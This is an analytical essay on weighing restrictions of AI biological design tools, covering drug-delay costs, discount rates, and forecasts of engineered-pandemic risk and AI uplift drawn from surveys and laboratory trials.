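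Regulators have not adopted limits of this kind. The FDA has issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence. But the first approach to trial design in that draft is still to match the customary error rate, which *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) presents as somewhat disappointing.

The same reasoning counts against uniform access rules for AI tools. A month's delay to work on pancreatic cancer does far more harm than a month's delay to work on hay fever, so a developer with limited staff to vet applicants could reasonably vet the pancreatic cancer researchers first. The analogy fails in one important way, because a patient who takes an unproven cancer drug bears most of the risk and can refuse it. Someone who dies in a pandemic that began with a misused design tool had no such choice and may have gained nothing from the research.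 Adding up life-years alone does not account for this difference.

### Golden Rice and the disputed starting date

Golden Rice is genetically modified to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The rice is the most quoted example of a technology whose delay led to deaths, largely because *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade because of the delay.

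They assumed that the rice would have been ready in 2002 and that farmers would have taken it up slowly at first, then faster, until its use levelled off. They counted permanent harm, such as death, blindness and stunted growth, separately from conditions that better nutrition could still cure. They then calculated that the hidden costs of the rice would have to be at least $199 million a year to justify waiting for more information about them. This is a break-even value, the value of an uncertain quantity at which costs and benefits are equal. A reader who finds hidden costs that high implausible can conclude that the delay was a mistake without knowing the true figure.

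Critics objected that the rice was not ready in 2002, and that other remedies for vitamin A deficiency exist, such as supplements and fortified food. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they had taken the date from experienced breeders, and that regulation was partly why the rice was late. Because the rules required separate approval for each insertion of the genes, developers had to pick one insertion and cross it into local varieties instead of putting the genes into many varieties at once. They added that the other remedies had not ended the deficiency in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

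The first reply is fair but doesn't justify the number. If the breeders would have needed until 2007 under any rules, more than half of the 1.4 million disappears, because the remaining years would have been the early ones, when few farmers were growing the rice. The dispute is about the last term of the delay formula, the share of the delay due to the restriction, which Wesseler and Zilberman in effect set close to 100%. The second reply shows that a need remained, but not that Indian families would have bought and eaten yellow rice. The estimate is better read as the loss in a favourable case, in which the technology worked on time and people wanted it.

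Estimates for AI tools can contain the same error. An analyst who assumes a cure would have arrived when a developer forecast it will blame the restriction for every year of delay after that date, including years the science would have needed anyway.

### From a month in the laboratory to a month for patients

All these studies concern treatments that existed or nearly did. Researchers use biological design tools much earlier, when they are choosing a target in the body and designing a molecule to act on it. *Treatment Access, Health Economics, and the Wave of a Magic Wand* reports that a drug took about eight years to go from discovery to approval in the 1960s and now takes 12 to 15, mainly because of the time needed to set up and run clinical trials.

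Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, has gone further in development than any other drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced on 9 September that the first patient had received it in Phase 3, the large trial that is normally the last before approval. The company's tools design small chemical molecules, so they are not all biological design tools in the strict sense, but a designed protein would have to go through the same sequence of trials. The dates below combine the company's plan, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), with the actual start date of the trial.

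| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| AI identifies the target | End of 2019 |
| First patient in Phase 3 | September 2026 |
| Last patient enrolled | November 2028 (planned) |
| First results | December 2029 (planned) |
| Application for approval | March 2030 (planned) |
| Approval | September 2030 (planned) |

The whole process would take almost 11 years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI gets the company from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." The last trial is a conventional one with 320 patients at about 50 hospitals. Each patient will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, which no design tool can shorten, and enrolling them all should take more than twice as long, 26 months.

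According to Insilico Medicine's own figures, given in its July announcement of the trial (Insilico Medicine, 2026), the early stage usually takes two and a half to four years without AI and 12 to 18 months with it. By these figures, AI saves one to three years. A restriction that made the tools useless would eliminate that saving, while one that slowed the AI-assisted early stage by 10% would add five to eight weeks.

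If each step begins as soon as the previous one ends, a drug that leaves the laboratory five weeks late is approved five weeks late. Long trials make those weeks a smaller percentage of the total time, but don't shorten the delay. The weeks matter in this disease because half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, so at least half of those diagnosed when the trial began will probably be dead by the planned approval date.

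The saving disappears when candidates have to queue for trials. Suppose a company has ten candidates ready and can afford two trials a year. A new candidate that joins the queue a month earlier still starts its trial at the same time. Shortages of eligible patients, trial hospitals or investors' money have the same effect. 金融界 reported that several experts at a forum in September said the growing number of candidate molecules was already putting pressure on laboratories and clinical research.

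When an analyst starts from laboratory time, the delay formula therefore needs one more term, the fraction of the lost time that ultimately delays patients' treatment. If the half-year in the opening example was laboratory time and only a fifth of it reached patients, the loss would fall from 2,500 life-years to 500. The fraction could be anywhere between zero and one, and no study appears to have measured it for AI tools. It is probably near one for a small biotechnology company with one promising drug and money in the bank, and may be near zero for a large company with a full pipeline.

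The fraction also rises in an emergency. In 2020 regulators and companies compressed the trials and approval of Covid vaccines into months, with what Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* calls "unprecedented net benefits" for health and the economy. When the later steps move that fast, losing a week in design is much more likely to delay the finished product by a week. This supports proposals such as the one by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues to lift limits on a pathogen's data during an outbreak.

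### More candidates, or better ones

Developers of AI tools can fairly reply to the argument about slow trials that speed may be the tools' smallest benefit. The tools may also produce more drug candidates, or candidates more likely to succeed. Rentosertib, for example, acts on a protein that drug companies had largely neglected in this disease. Without AI, the drug might never have existed, rather than just arriving three years later.

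When trial places are scarce, having more drug candidates is of limited use, although a company with 20 to choose from can pick better than one with five. Better candidates help even when the number of trials is fixed. Suppose the industry starts 100 trial programmes a year and AI tools raise the success rate from 10% to 12%. Patients get 12 new drugs from that year's programmes instead of ten, with no change in development speed. If a restriction prevents this, and equivalents of the two missing drugs arrive five years later, patients lose ten drug-years of benefit. If ten successful drugs are each delayed by half a year, patients lose five. On these invented numbers, losing the two-point improvement in the success rate does twice the damage of a six-month delay, and a shortage of trial places does not reduce that damage.

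The evidence that AI raises the success rate is still limited. Insilico has nominated 31 candidates, and regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials, but only rentosertib has entered Phase 3. In its earlier trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was short. *AI Meets IPF* notes that several other drugs for the disease have failed at a late stage. Speakers at the September forum also cautioned that faster discovery does not by itself mean more drugs succeed.

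An analyst can include a gain in the quality of drug candidates as a separate scenario with its own probability, but shouldn't add it to the speed estimate as if both were established. The size of any gain will take years to measure. If a restriction imposed in 2026 made candidates worse, the effect would probably not appear in approval rates until the mid-2030s.

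## Discounting benefits that arrive late and harms that may never come

If a restriction slows drug design today, most of the patients it harms will fall ill in the late 2030s. The attack it might prevent could come next year, in 40 years or never. To add up effects that occur at such different times, analysts discount them, giving later effects less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 100 deaths 15 years from now count about as much as 64 deaths today.

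Analysts discount because people are impatient and expect to be richer later, and because the future is uncertain. These reasons don't apply equally to money, lives and the survival of humanity, and much of the disagreement about discounting comes from using one rate for all three.

### The Ramsey rule

The usual starting point is a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r = δ + μg*

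Here *r* is the discount rate. The first term, *δ*, is pure time preference, the extra weight that people give a benefit just because it comes sooner. The second term adjusts for growing incomes, where *g* is the yearly growth in average consumption per person and *μ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *μ* is 1, someone who is twice as rich gains half as much wellbeing from an extra pound.

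HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British guidance, gives a value for each part of the discount rate. Impatience is 0.5%, *μ* is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, which makes 2.5%. The Treasury adds 1% for unpredictable disruptions such as natural disasters, which brings the rate to 3.5%. More than half of that rate comes from the expectation that people will be richer.

The part of the discount rate that reflects rising incomes suits money better than survival. A thousand pounds matters less to a rich patient than to a poor one, but an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable because the patient's income has risen. HM Treasury therefore left the income part out when it discounted health, and used 1.5%. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about extinction, arguing that richer people would, if anything, lose more from ruin. A commenter quoted the passage under Matt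 Clancy's forum post *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*.

Another way to get the same result is to convert health into money and discount it at the ordinary rate, but let the monetary value of health rise over time, perhaps by 2% a year. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended this approach. At an ordinary rate of 3%, it amounts to discounting health at about 1%.

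An analyst can easily discount future dollars but forget to raise the dollar value of a life-year as incomes grow. Suppose someone values every life-year at $100,000, whatever its date, and then discounts the dollars at 3% a year. A life-year saved in 30 years counts for 41% as much as one saved today. If the value rises by 2% a year, the later life-year counts for 75% as much. An analyst who keeps the value fixed therefore unintentionally applies the discount for rising incomes to survival as well.

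Pure time preference, which means valuing something less only because it comes later, is harder to justify than it looks. The fact that people may prefer their own pleasures sooner is a weak reason for a government to count a stranger's death in 2060 for less than one now. HM Treasury accepted the conclusion of the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change, that pure time preference is not ethically defensible where a policy makes large and irreversible transfers from the future to the present. It is unclear whether people prefer even their own good health sooner. Hayden Holmes, in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, points out that nobody can save health for later, and that many people would accept slightly worse health now in return for better health when they are old.

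### What a delay costs

Take a discovery that would produce a benefit worth *B* every year from now on. With continuous discounting, a benefit that comes *t* years from now has a weight of *e*^(−*rt*), where *e* is the constant 2.718. Adding up all the weighted years gives *B/r*. If the discovery arrives *L* years late, the same stream starts later, so its value today is (*B/r*)*e*^(−*rL*). The difference is the cost of the delay:

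*cost of delay = (B/r)(1 − e^(−rL))*

When *rL* is small, 1 − *e*^(−*rL*) is close to *rL*, so the two *r*s cancel and the loss is close to *B × L*. A delay of *L* years then means losing about *L* years of benefit, as in the earlier drug examples.

The table shows the loss from a delay, in years of benefit, and then the weight of a benefit that starts in 15 years, about as long as a new drug takes to go from discovery to approval.

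| Discount rate | Cost of a one-year delay | Cost of a five-year delay | Weight of a benefit that starts in 15 years | Cost of a one-year delay to that benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.99 | 4.8 | 80% | 0.79 |
| 3% | 0.99 | 4.6 | 64% | 0.63 |
| 7% | 0.97 | 4.2 | 35% | 0.34 |

The choice of discount rate hardly matters for a benefit that is ready now. Whether a one-year delay means losing 0.97 or 0.99 years of benefit makes little difference when the estimate of the benefit may be wrong by a factor of ten. For a benefit that is 15 years away, raising the rate from 1.5% to 7% cuts the discounted loss by more than half. If patients lose the 2,500 life-years expected in the earlier example of a delayed drug around 2041, the discounted loss is about 2,000 life-years at 1.5%, 1,600 at 3% and 875 at 7%.

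### The official rates in 2026

American agencies currently use discount rates of 3% and 7%. The White House budget office (OMB) set both in its 2003 Circular A-4, with 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on private investment. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced them with a single rate of 2%. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the draft had proposed 1.7%. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the 2023 revision and reinstated the 2003 circular, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OMB also publishes new rates every year for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, but these do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB 2026).

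The British government cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the October 2026 Budget, the first change since 2003. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. One recommendation was to end the separate 1.5% rate for health, so analysts preparing a British appraisal should check the current guidance before using it.

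The European Commission's 2021 guidelines for impact assessments recommend a discount rate of 3%, down from 4% in the previous edition. One study of mandatory DNA screening in the EU uses the older rate.

Some places allow lower discount rates for health benefits, but it can be hard to qualify for them. NICE, which advises the English health service on which drugs to fund, allows a rate of 1.5% for treatments that restore very ill patients to near-full health for a long time. *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* found that 14 appraisals between 2007 and March 2026 referred to this rate, but only four met the conditions for it.

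So analysts assessing a restriction on a biological design tool could discount the same lost research at 7% in Washington and 3% in London. Neither government chose its rate with pandemics or drug discovery in mind. An analyst who is free to choose the rate would do better to discount lives at 1% to 2% and money at around 3%, and to show whether the conclusion changes at 7%.

### Why the rate might fall over time

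The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The analyst should average the weights that the two rates give to a future outcome, rather than use the average rate of 4%, because the calculation multiplies the outcome by a weight.

Discount rates of 1% and 7% give an outcome 10 years away weights of 90% and 50%. The average weight is 70%, which corresponds to a single rate of about 3.6%. At 100 years the weights are 37% and 0.1%, and their average of 18% corresponds to a rate of 1.7%. Nearly all of that average comes from the 1% case, so the equivalent rate approaches 1% further into the future.

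Britain adopted discount rates that fall over time in 2003. Until October, its standard rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. Freeman and Groom tested the case for falling rates on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They found that ordinary ups and downs in the economy were too small and short-lived to justify much of a fall, and that a substantial fall was justified only if growth might settle at a permanently different level. They recommended a flatter schedule of 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% over the same periods.

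On that schedule, a benefit in 100 years has a weight of 7.8%, compared with 5.2% at a constant 3% rate. They declined to recommend any rate beyond 125 years, because tiny changes in the assumptions have enormous effects, and asked for an explicit analysis of who gains and who loses.

### When the catastrophe comes later than the cure

Discounting reduces the weight of a catastrophe and a cure by the same proportion if both would happen in the same year. The discount rate therefore affects whether research benefits outweigh prevented deaths only when one comes before the other. If both are 15 years away, the rate doesn't change which is larger.

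Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction delays a treatment, causing 600 deaths in ten years' time, but prevents 1,000 expected deaths in 40 years' time. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the 600 deaths count as 516 and the 1,000 as 549, so the restriction is worth having. At 3% they count as 444 and 301, so it isn't. The deaths caused and prevented have equal weight at about 1.7%. An analyst would have supported this restriction using the British health rate of early 2026 and opposed it using the ordinary rate.

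An attack could also come soon after a model's release, with the new medicines arriving more than a decade later. A high discount rate then favours the restriction. People who want tighter controls sometimes object to discounting on principle, but it strengthens their case when the danger is near-term.

Protection against disasters may also warrant a lower discount rate than other benefits. Most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least, whereas protection against a pandemic helps when society is in trouble. Freeman and Groom call projects that help in bad times social insurance, and give pandemic preparedness and some counter-terrorism as examples. They recommended discounting such projects at 1.5% for the first 30 years, then 1% and finally 0.75%. On that schedule, a benefit in 100 years counts for 34% as much as the same benefit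 today, more than four times the weight an ordinary benefit would get.

A restriction that made an engineered pandemic less likely would seem to qualify for the lower discount rate, but so would any vaccine or diagnostics research that it slowed. Giving the lower rate to only one of them would be inconsistent. The lost work on cancer and antivenoms would still get the ordinary rate.

Multiplying a catastrophe's harm by its probability already accounts for the chance that it never comes, so that chance should not also raise the discount rate. Doing both would count it twice. The old British rate carried some risk of double counting because its extra 1% was partly an allowance for disasters.

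### "Astronomical Waste"

All the examples so far count only people who die. A catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent future generations from being born, so the result would depend on whether we count them too.

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what follows from counting future lives in full. He assumed that humanity could one day settle the surrounding galaxies and estimated how many people they could support. Even on his most conservative estimate, every second of delay means 100 trillion fewer potential lives.

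Bostrom took this as a reason to put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speeding up technology, although it sounds like an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, and he concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than that.

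In the delay formula, the length of delay that a cut in risk justifies depends heavily on the discount rate. A one-percentage-point cut is worth 1% of the whole stream of benefits, or 0.01 × *B/r*. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a delay of only six months loses that much. Without discounting, the same cut justifies a delay of ten million years.

Bostrom recognised that his conclusion also depends on counting people who don't yet exist. Someone who cares only about people alive now has more reason to want speed, since those people will miss any benefits that arrive after they die. Many philosophers reject the view that humanity's value simply grows with the number of people.

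The argument is also limited to the part of the tail risk that involves extinction or a permanent collapse. A pandemic that killed 5% of the world's population would be horrific, but if the survivors rebuilt within a century, the loss would be very small on Bostrom's scale. Anyone who uses the argument to support a restriction has to show that the restriction affects the chance of extinction or permanent collapse.

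### The dispute over Clancy's discount rate

The most detailed exchange on this question is about *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), which compares the historical benefits of science with forecasts of engineered pandemics. Clancy discounts at 2% a year, but not out of impatience. He would count future people's wellbeing the same as anyone's today if a policy's effects on them were known.

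His reason is uncertainty. He estimates the effects of science from long-run trends in income and health, and each year there is some chance that the world will change so much that those trends no longer tell us anything. He gives this a probability of 2% a year, from three sources:

- 1.6% for AI that transforms society, which amounts to a 27.5% chance by 2043. A panel at Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked, had given estimates from about 10% to 45%.
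- 0.3% for a major break in economic growth, because one study found only one such break, in the 1930s, since about 1700.
- 0.08% for human extinction from causes other than AI, based on Ord's estimates.

At 2%, an effect loses half its weight in about 34 years. Forecasters' answers in a tournament on existential risk imply a chance of only 0.05% to 0.7% a year, while using the top of the Open Philanthropy range instead would raise the total to about 3.3%. Clancy considers 2% cautious because the new dangers in his model arrive before the benefits, so a higher rate strengthens the case for slowing science down.

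Critics who commented on his forum post raised a different objection, that constant discounting gives almost no weight to people in the distant future. At an annual rate of 2%, a civilisation 10,000 years from now has a weight of roughly 1 in 10^88. One critic argued that, by this logic, people 10,000 years ago should have accepted a slightly better meal in exchange for present civilisation never existing. The critic wrote that even a 1% rate amounts to not caring about future humans in any substantial way.

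Defenders of a constant discount rate replied that nobody 10,000 years ago faced such a choice or could have known it if they had. Forecasting even ten years ahead is difficult, and a constant rate is a simple way to represent how forecasts get less reliable the further ahead they look. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, the probability of surviving falls exponentially, as discounted value does under a constant rate, so a constant rate would be correct.

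The critics had two good answers. The first is that uncertainty grows more slowly further into the future, since we know almost as much about the year 1,000,010 as about the year 1,000,000. The second is that extinction is the one event whose distant effects are easy to predict, because if humanity dies out this century, there will almost certainly be no humans in 10,000 years. One critic suggested a discount rate of 1% for the next few years, 0.1% for a few hundred years and 0.01% for a few thousand. Another commenter noted that uncertainty about the right rate also leads to a discount rate that falls over time, as Weitzman argued.

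Clancy's discount rate is reasonable for the income and health gains from a year of research, because those estimates depend on trends that may not continue. It is a poor rate for survival, which would still matter even if transformative AI made the old trends useless for prediction. People who lived through that change might have better lives than ours.

Clancy partly allows for this. When he considers extinction, he drops the assumption that science has no effect on what happens after the trends break, and asks how many years of present-day welfare the future would have to be worth for faster science to do net harm. In one version of his model, the answer is about 100 years using the biosecurity experts' forecasts, and far higher using the much lower forecasts of the superforecasters, who have a good record on short-term questions.

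The discount rate can determine whether the future is worth more or less than 100 years of the present. If population and welfare stayed as they are, discounting survival at 2% a year would make the whole future worth 50 years of the present. The critic's schedule would make it worth about 2,000 years, if its vague periods are taken to be 10, 300 and 3,000 years. A reader who trusts the experts' forecasts would therefore support faster science at the 2% rate but oppose it under the critic's schedule.

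## Estimating the probability and size of a biological catastrophe

The case for restricting a biological design tool, like the result of Clancy's model, depends on which forecast of engineered pandemics a reader believes. To estimate the deaths a restriction would avert, an analyst can multiply four factors:

*expected deaths averted a year = yearly chance of an event × deaths if it happens × share the tool adds × share of that addition the restriction removes*

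Suppose the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% without the tool, and such an epidemic would kill two million people on average. If the tool raises that chance by a tenth, to 0.33%, and restricting the tool removes half of the increase, the restriction averts 300 expected deaths a year.

The evidence for the factors is uneven. History and surveys of forecasters give some idea of the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Experiments have tested how much chatbots help novices, but not how much a protein or genome model helps an expert. Nearly all estimates of how much risk a restriction removes are opinion. The number of deaths may be the most uncertain factor, because the events that matter most have never happened.

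The uncertainties in these factors also multiply. If the yearly chance is between 0.1% and 0.3%, the death toll between one million and ten million, the tool's share between 5% and 50%, and the restriction's share between 10% and 50%, the estimate ranges from 5 to 7,500 deaths a year.

### The yearly chance of an event

The historical record contains many small attacks and no catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or one a year. Only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. States did more harm. They used, or may have used, biological weapons 18 times between 1915 and 2000, mostly before the treaty that now bans them. The worst case, a Japanese attack in China, started a regional outbreak and killed an estimated 30,000 people. From this record, Millett and Snyder-Beattie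 put the chance of an attack that kills thousands to tens of thousands at about 1% a year. Analysts have to estimate the chance of anything larger by extrapolating or asking people for their judgement.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for theirs between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. One question was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, within a five-year period. For the years to 2030, the median superforecaster gave a probability of 0.25% and the median expert 1.22%. For the period to 2100, the medians were 4% for superforecasters and 10.25% for biorisk experts, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

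Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Williams warns against treating the group as representative, because the organisers recruited partly among people who study existential risk. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, which asked about worse events, and the two sides disagreed more about these. For an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' median probability was 0.8% and the biorisk experts' was 3%. For extinction, the figures were 0.01% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

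The biorisk experts' median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. This is also hard to reconcile with their 3% chance of a pathogen that kills 800 million, even though that estimate covers a longer period. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a catastrophe could happen. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* argues that the leading estimates of existential catastrophe from biology, between 1% and 3.3% by 2100, are too high.

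A narrower 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The death toll in the tournament's question was about 800 times higher. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. Most of them had doctorates, and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

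The survey then asked how the risk would change if AI reached particular abilities. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% a year if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The EU study of DNA screening relies on this figure. Most respondents didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

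Taken literally, this means that the median expert should have put the risk at 1.5% as soon as the result came out. A later survey casts doubt on that. After o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028, through accident or attack, would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median was again 0.3%. The panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about o3, but if passing the test multiplied the risk by five, the later group should have given a higher figure. Perhaps people find an ability more alarming when it is hypothetical than after it has arrived and nothing terrible has followed.

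The later group's forecasts also varied very widely. A quarter of the group gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. Sixty-five of the group answered again after learning that AI had helped novices less than expected in a laboratory trial, and the median fell to 0.2%. The spread narrowed too, but by then they had seen one another's forecasts, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

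Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated a 0.15% chance per year, without further help from AI, of an attack that starts an epidemic. The estimate covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups. The table gives the forecasts as yearly probabilities, which for the tournament means spreading the probability evenly over about eight years.

| Source | Event | Who answered | Yearly chance |
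|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | Superforecasters | 0.03% |
| 2022 tournament | Same | Experts | 0.15% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 | 46 experts | 0.3% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 77 forecasters, then 65 | 0.3%, then 0.2% |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or tiny group | Righetti, then 11 reviewers | 0.15%, then 0.1% |

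All of these figures are between 0.03% and 0.3%, but the events differ so much in size and cause that the similarity means little. Multiplying the 0.3% by 80 million deaths, for example, would combine the probability of one event with the size of another. Figures that include accidents also overstate what a restriction aimed at attackers could prevent.

Experience can't show which forecast is right, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely under either one. The chance is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and still 86% if it is 1.5%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibrating such estimates against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge.

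### What a tool adds

Most of the evidence on uplift concerns general chatbots, which do very well on written tests. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% on the virology troubleshooting test, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The headline result, "4.16 times more accurate", is a ratio of odds, while accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half.

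*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in these tests are no longer informative because models have improved. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risk.

Laboratory results are much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use leading chatbots with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with chatbots finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

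So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold uplift from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a 1.5-fold uplift.

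The result surprised most forecasters. The median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues had expected 27% of the chatbot group to succeed and 12% of the others. Superforecasters were the most accurate, expecting 16% and 8%. Virologists, the specialists who know laboratory work best, were the least accurate. They expected 40% and 30%, overestimating what beginners can do in a laboratory with or without AI.

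*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the chatbots and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Another common explanation for the poor results is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing. Better chatbots would change little if that were the only cause, but wrong advice is a problem they can reduce. Models from 2026 do better, so the trial's result may already be out of date. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models.

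Developers run smaller trials before they release a model, usually without laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the human trials since 2023. Several early trials found no significant uplift, while in a later controlled trial Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.7. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether novices planned better with the company's new model than with Kimi K3, an existing model from another developer. That is the right comparison for estimating what a tool adds, because a potential attacker could already use the existing model. But participants had five hours and wrote only a plan, and Reflection acknowledges that the test leaves out laboratory skill, access to materials and whether the plan would work.

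*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews this literature and focuses on how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure only whether people can do something, not how many want to, how many the police would stop, or how many attacks would fail to spread.

Righetti tried to bridge that gap with a model of six factors: how many people have relevant training, what share could produce a virus, what share would get past the obstacles to an attack, what share would try in a given year, how often an attempt would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to produce a virus and gave attackers competent help with planning. The estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of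 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 0.6% for the same scenario, or 8,000 expected deaths a year.

Most of the increase comes from the roughly 20 million graduates. When the share who could produce a virus rises from 1% to 11%, the number of capable people rises from about 200,000 to 2.2 million. The model multiplies this number by the share who would try, which Righetti estimates at about 0.03 per million a year without AI and 0.06 per million with it. No trial can measure that share. If it is ten times smaller than Righetti estimates, the risk is also ten times smaller, regardless of the laboratory results.

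Evidence about intent is scarce and hard to interpret. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The concealment is worrying, but a legitimate scientist in a country where a service is unavailable also has a reason to hide their location, and many steps separate a suspicious request from an attack.

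Forecasters also disagree with Righetti about how much laboratory skill matters. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with chatbots succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. The median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A gap of 20 percentage points therefore roughly doubled the forecast risk, whereas in Righetti's scenario an increase of ten points, together with the planning help, multiplied it by almost seven. The scenarios differ, but part of the disagreement must come from beliefs about everything outside the laboratory. These sources are also not fully independent, because Righetti co-authored both the laboratory trial and the 2025 survey.

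None of this measures the uplift from biological design tools, which mainly help people who already have skills. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested how much AI helps experts do something dangerous. The closest estimate comes from another of Righetti's scenarios, in which AI also helps attackers identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. In that scenario, expected deaths rise to 50,000 a year, with a range from 3,000 to almost a million.

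It may not be possible to assign each tool its own share of the risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, notes that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole project. Suppose a chatbot and a design tool are each harmless alone but together add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. Removing either one would eliminate all of that added risk. Two analysts, each assessing one tool, could therefore both credit their restriction with the full reduction, and their estimates would add up to 0.2 points, twice the risk the tools add together.

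### What a restriction would remove

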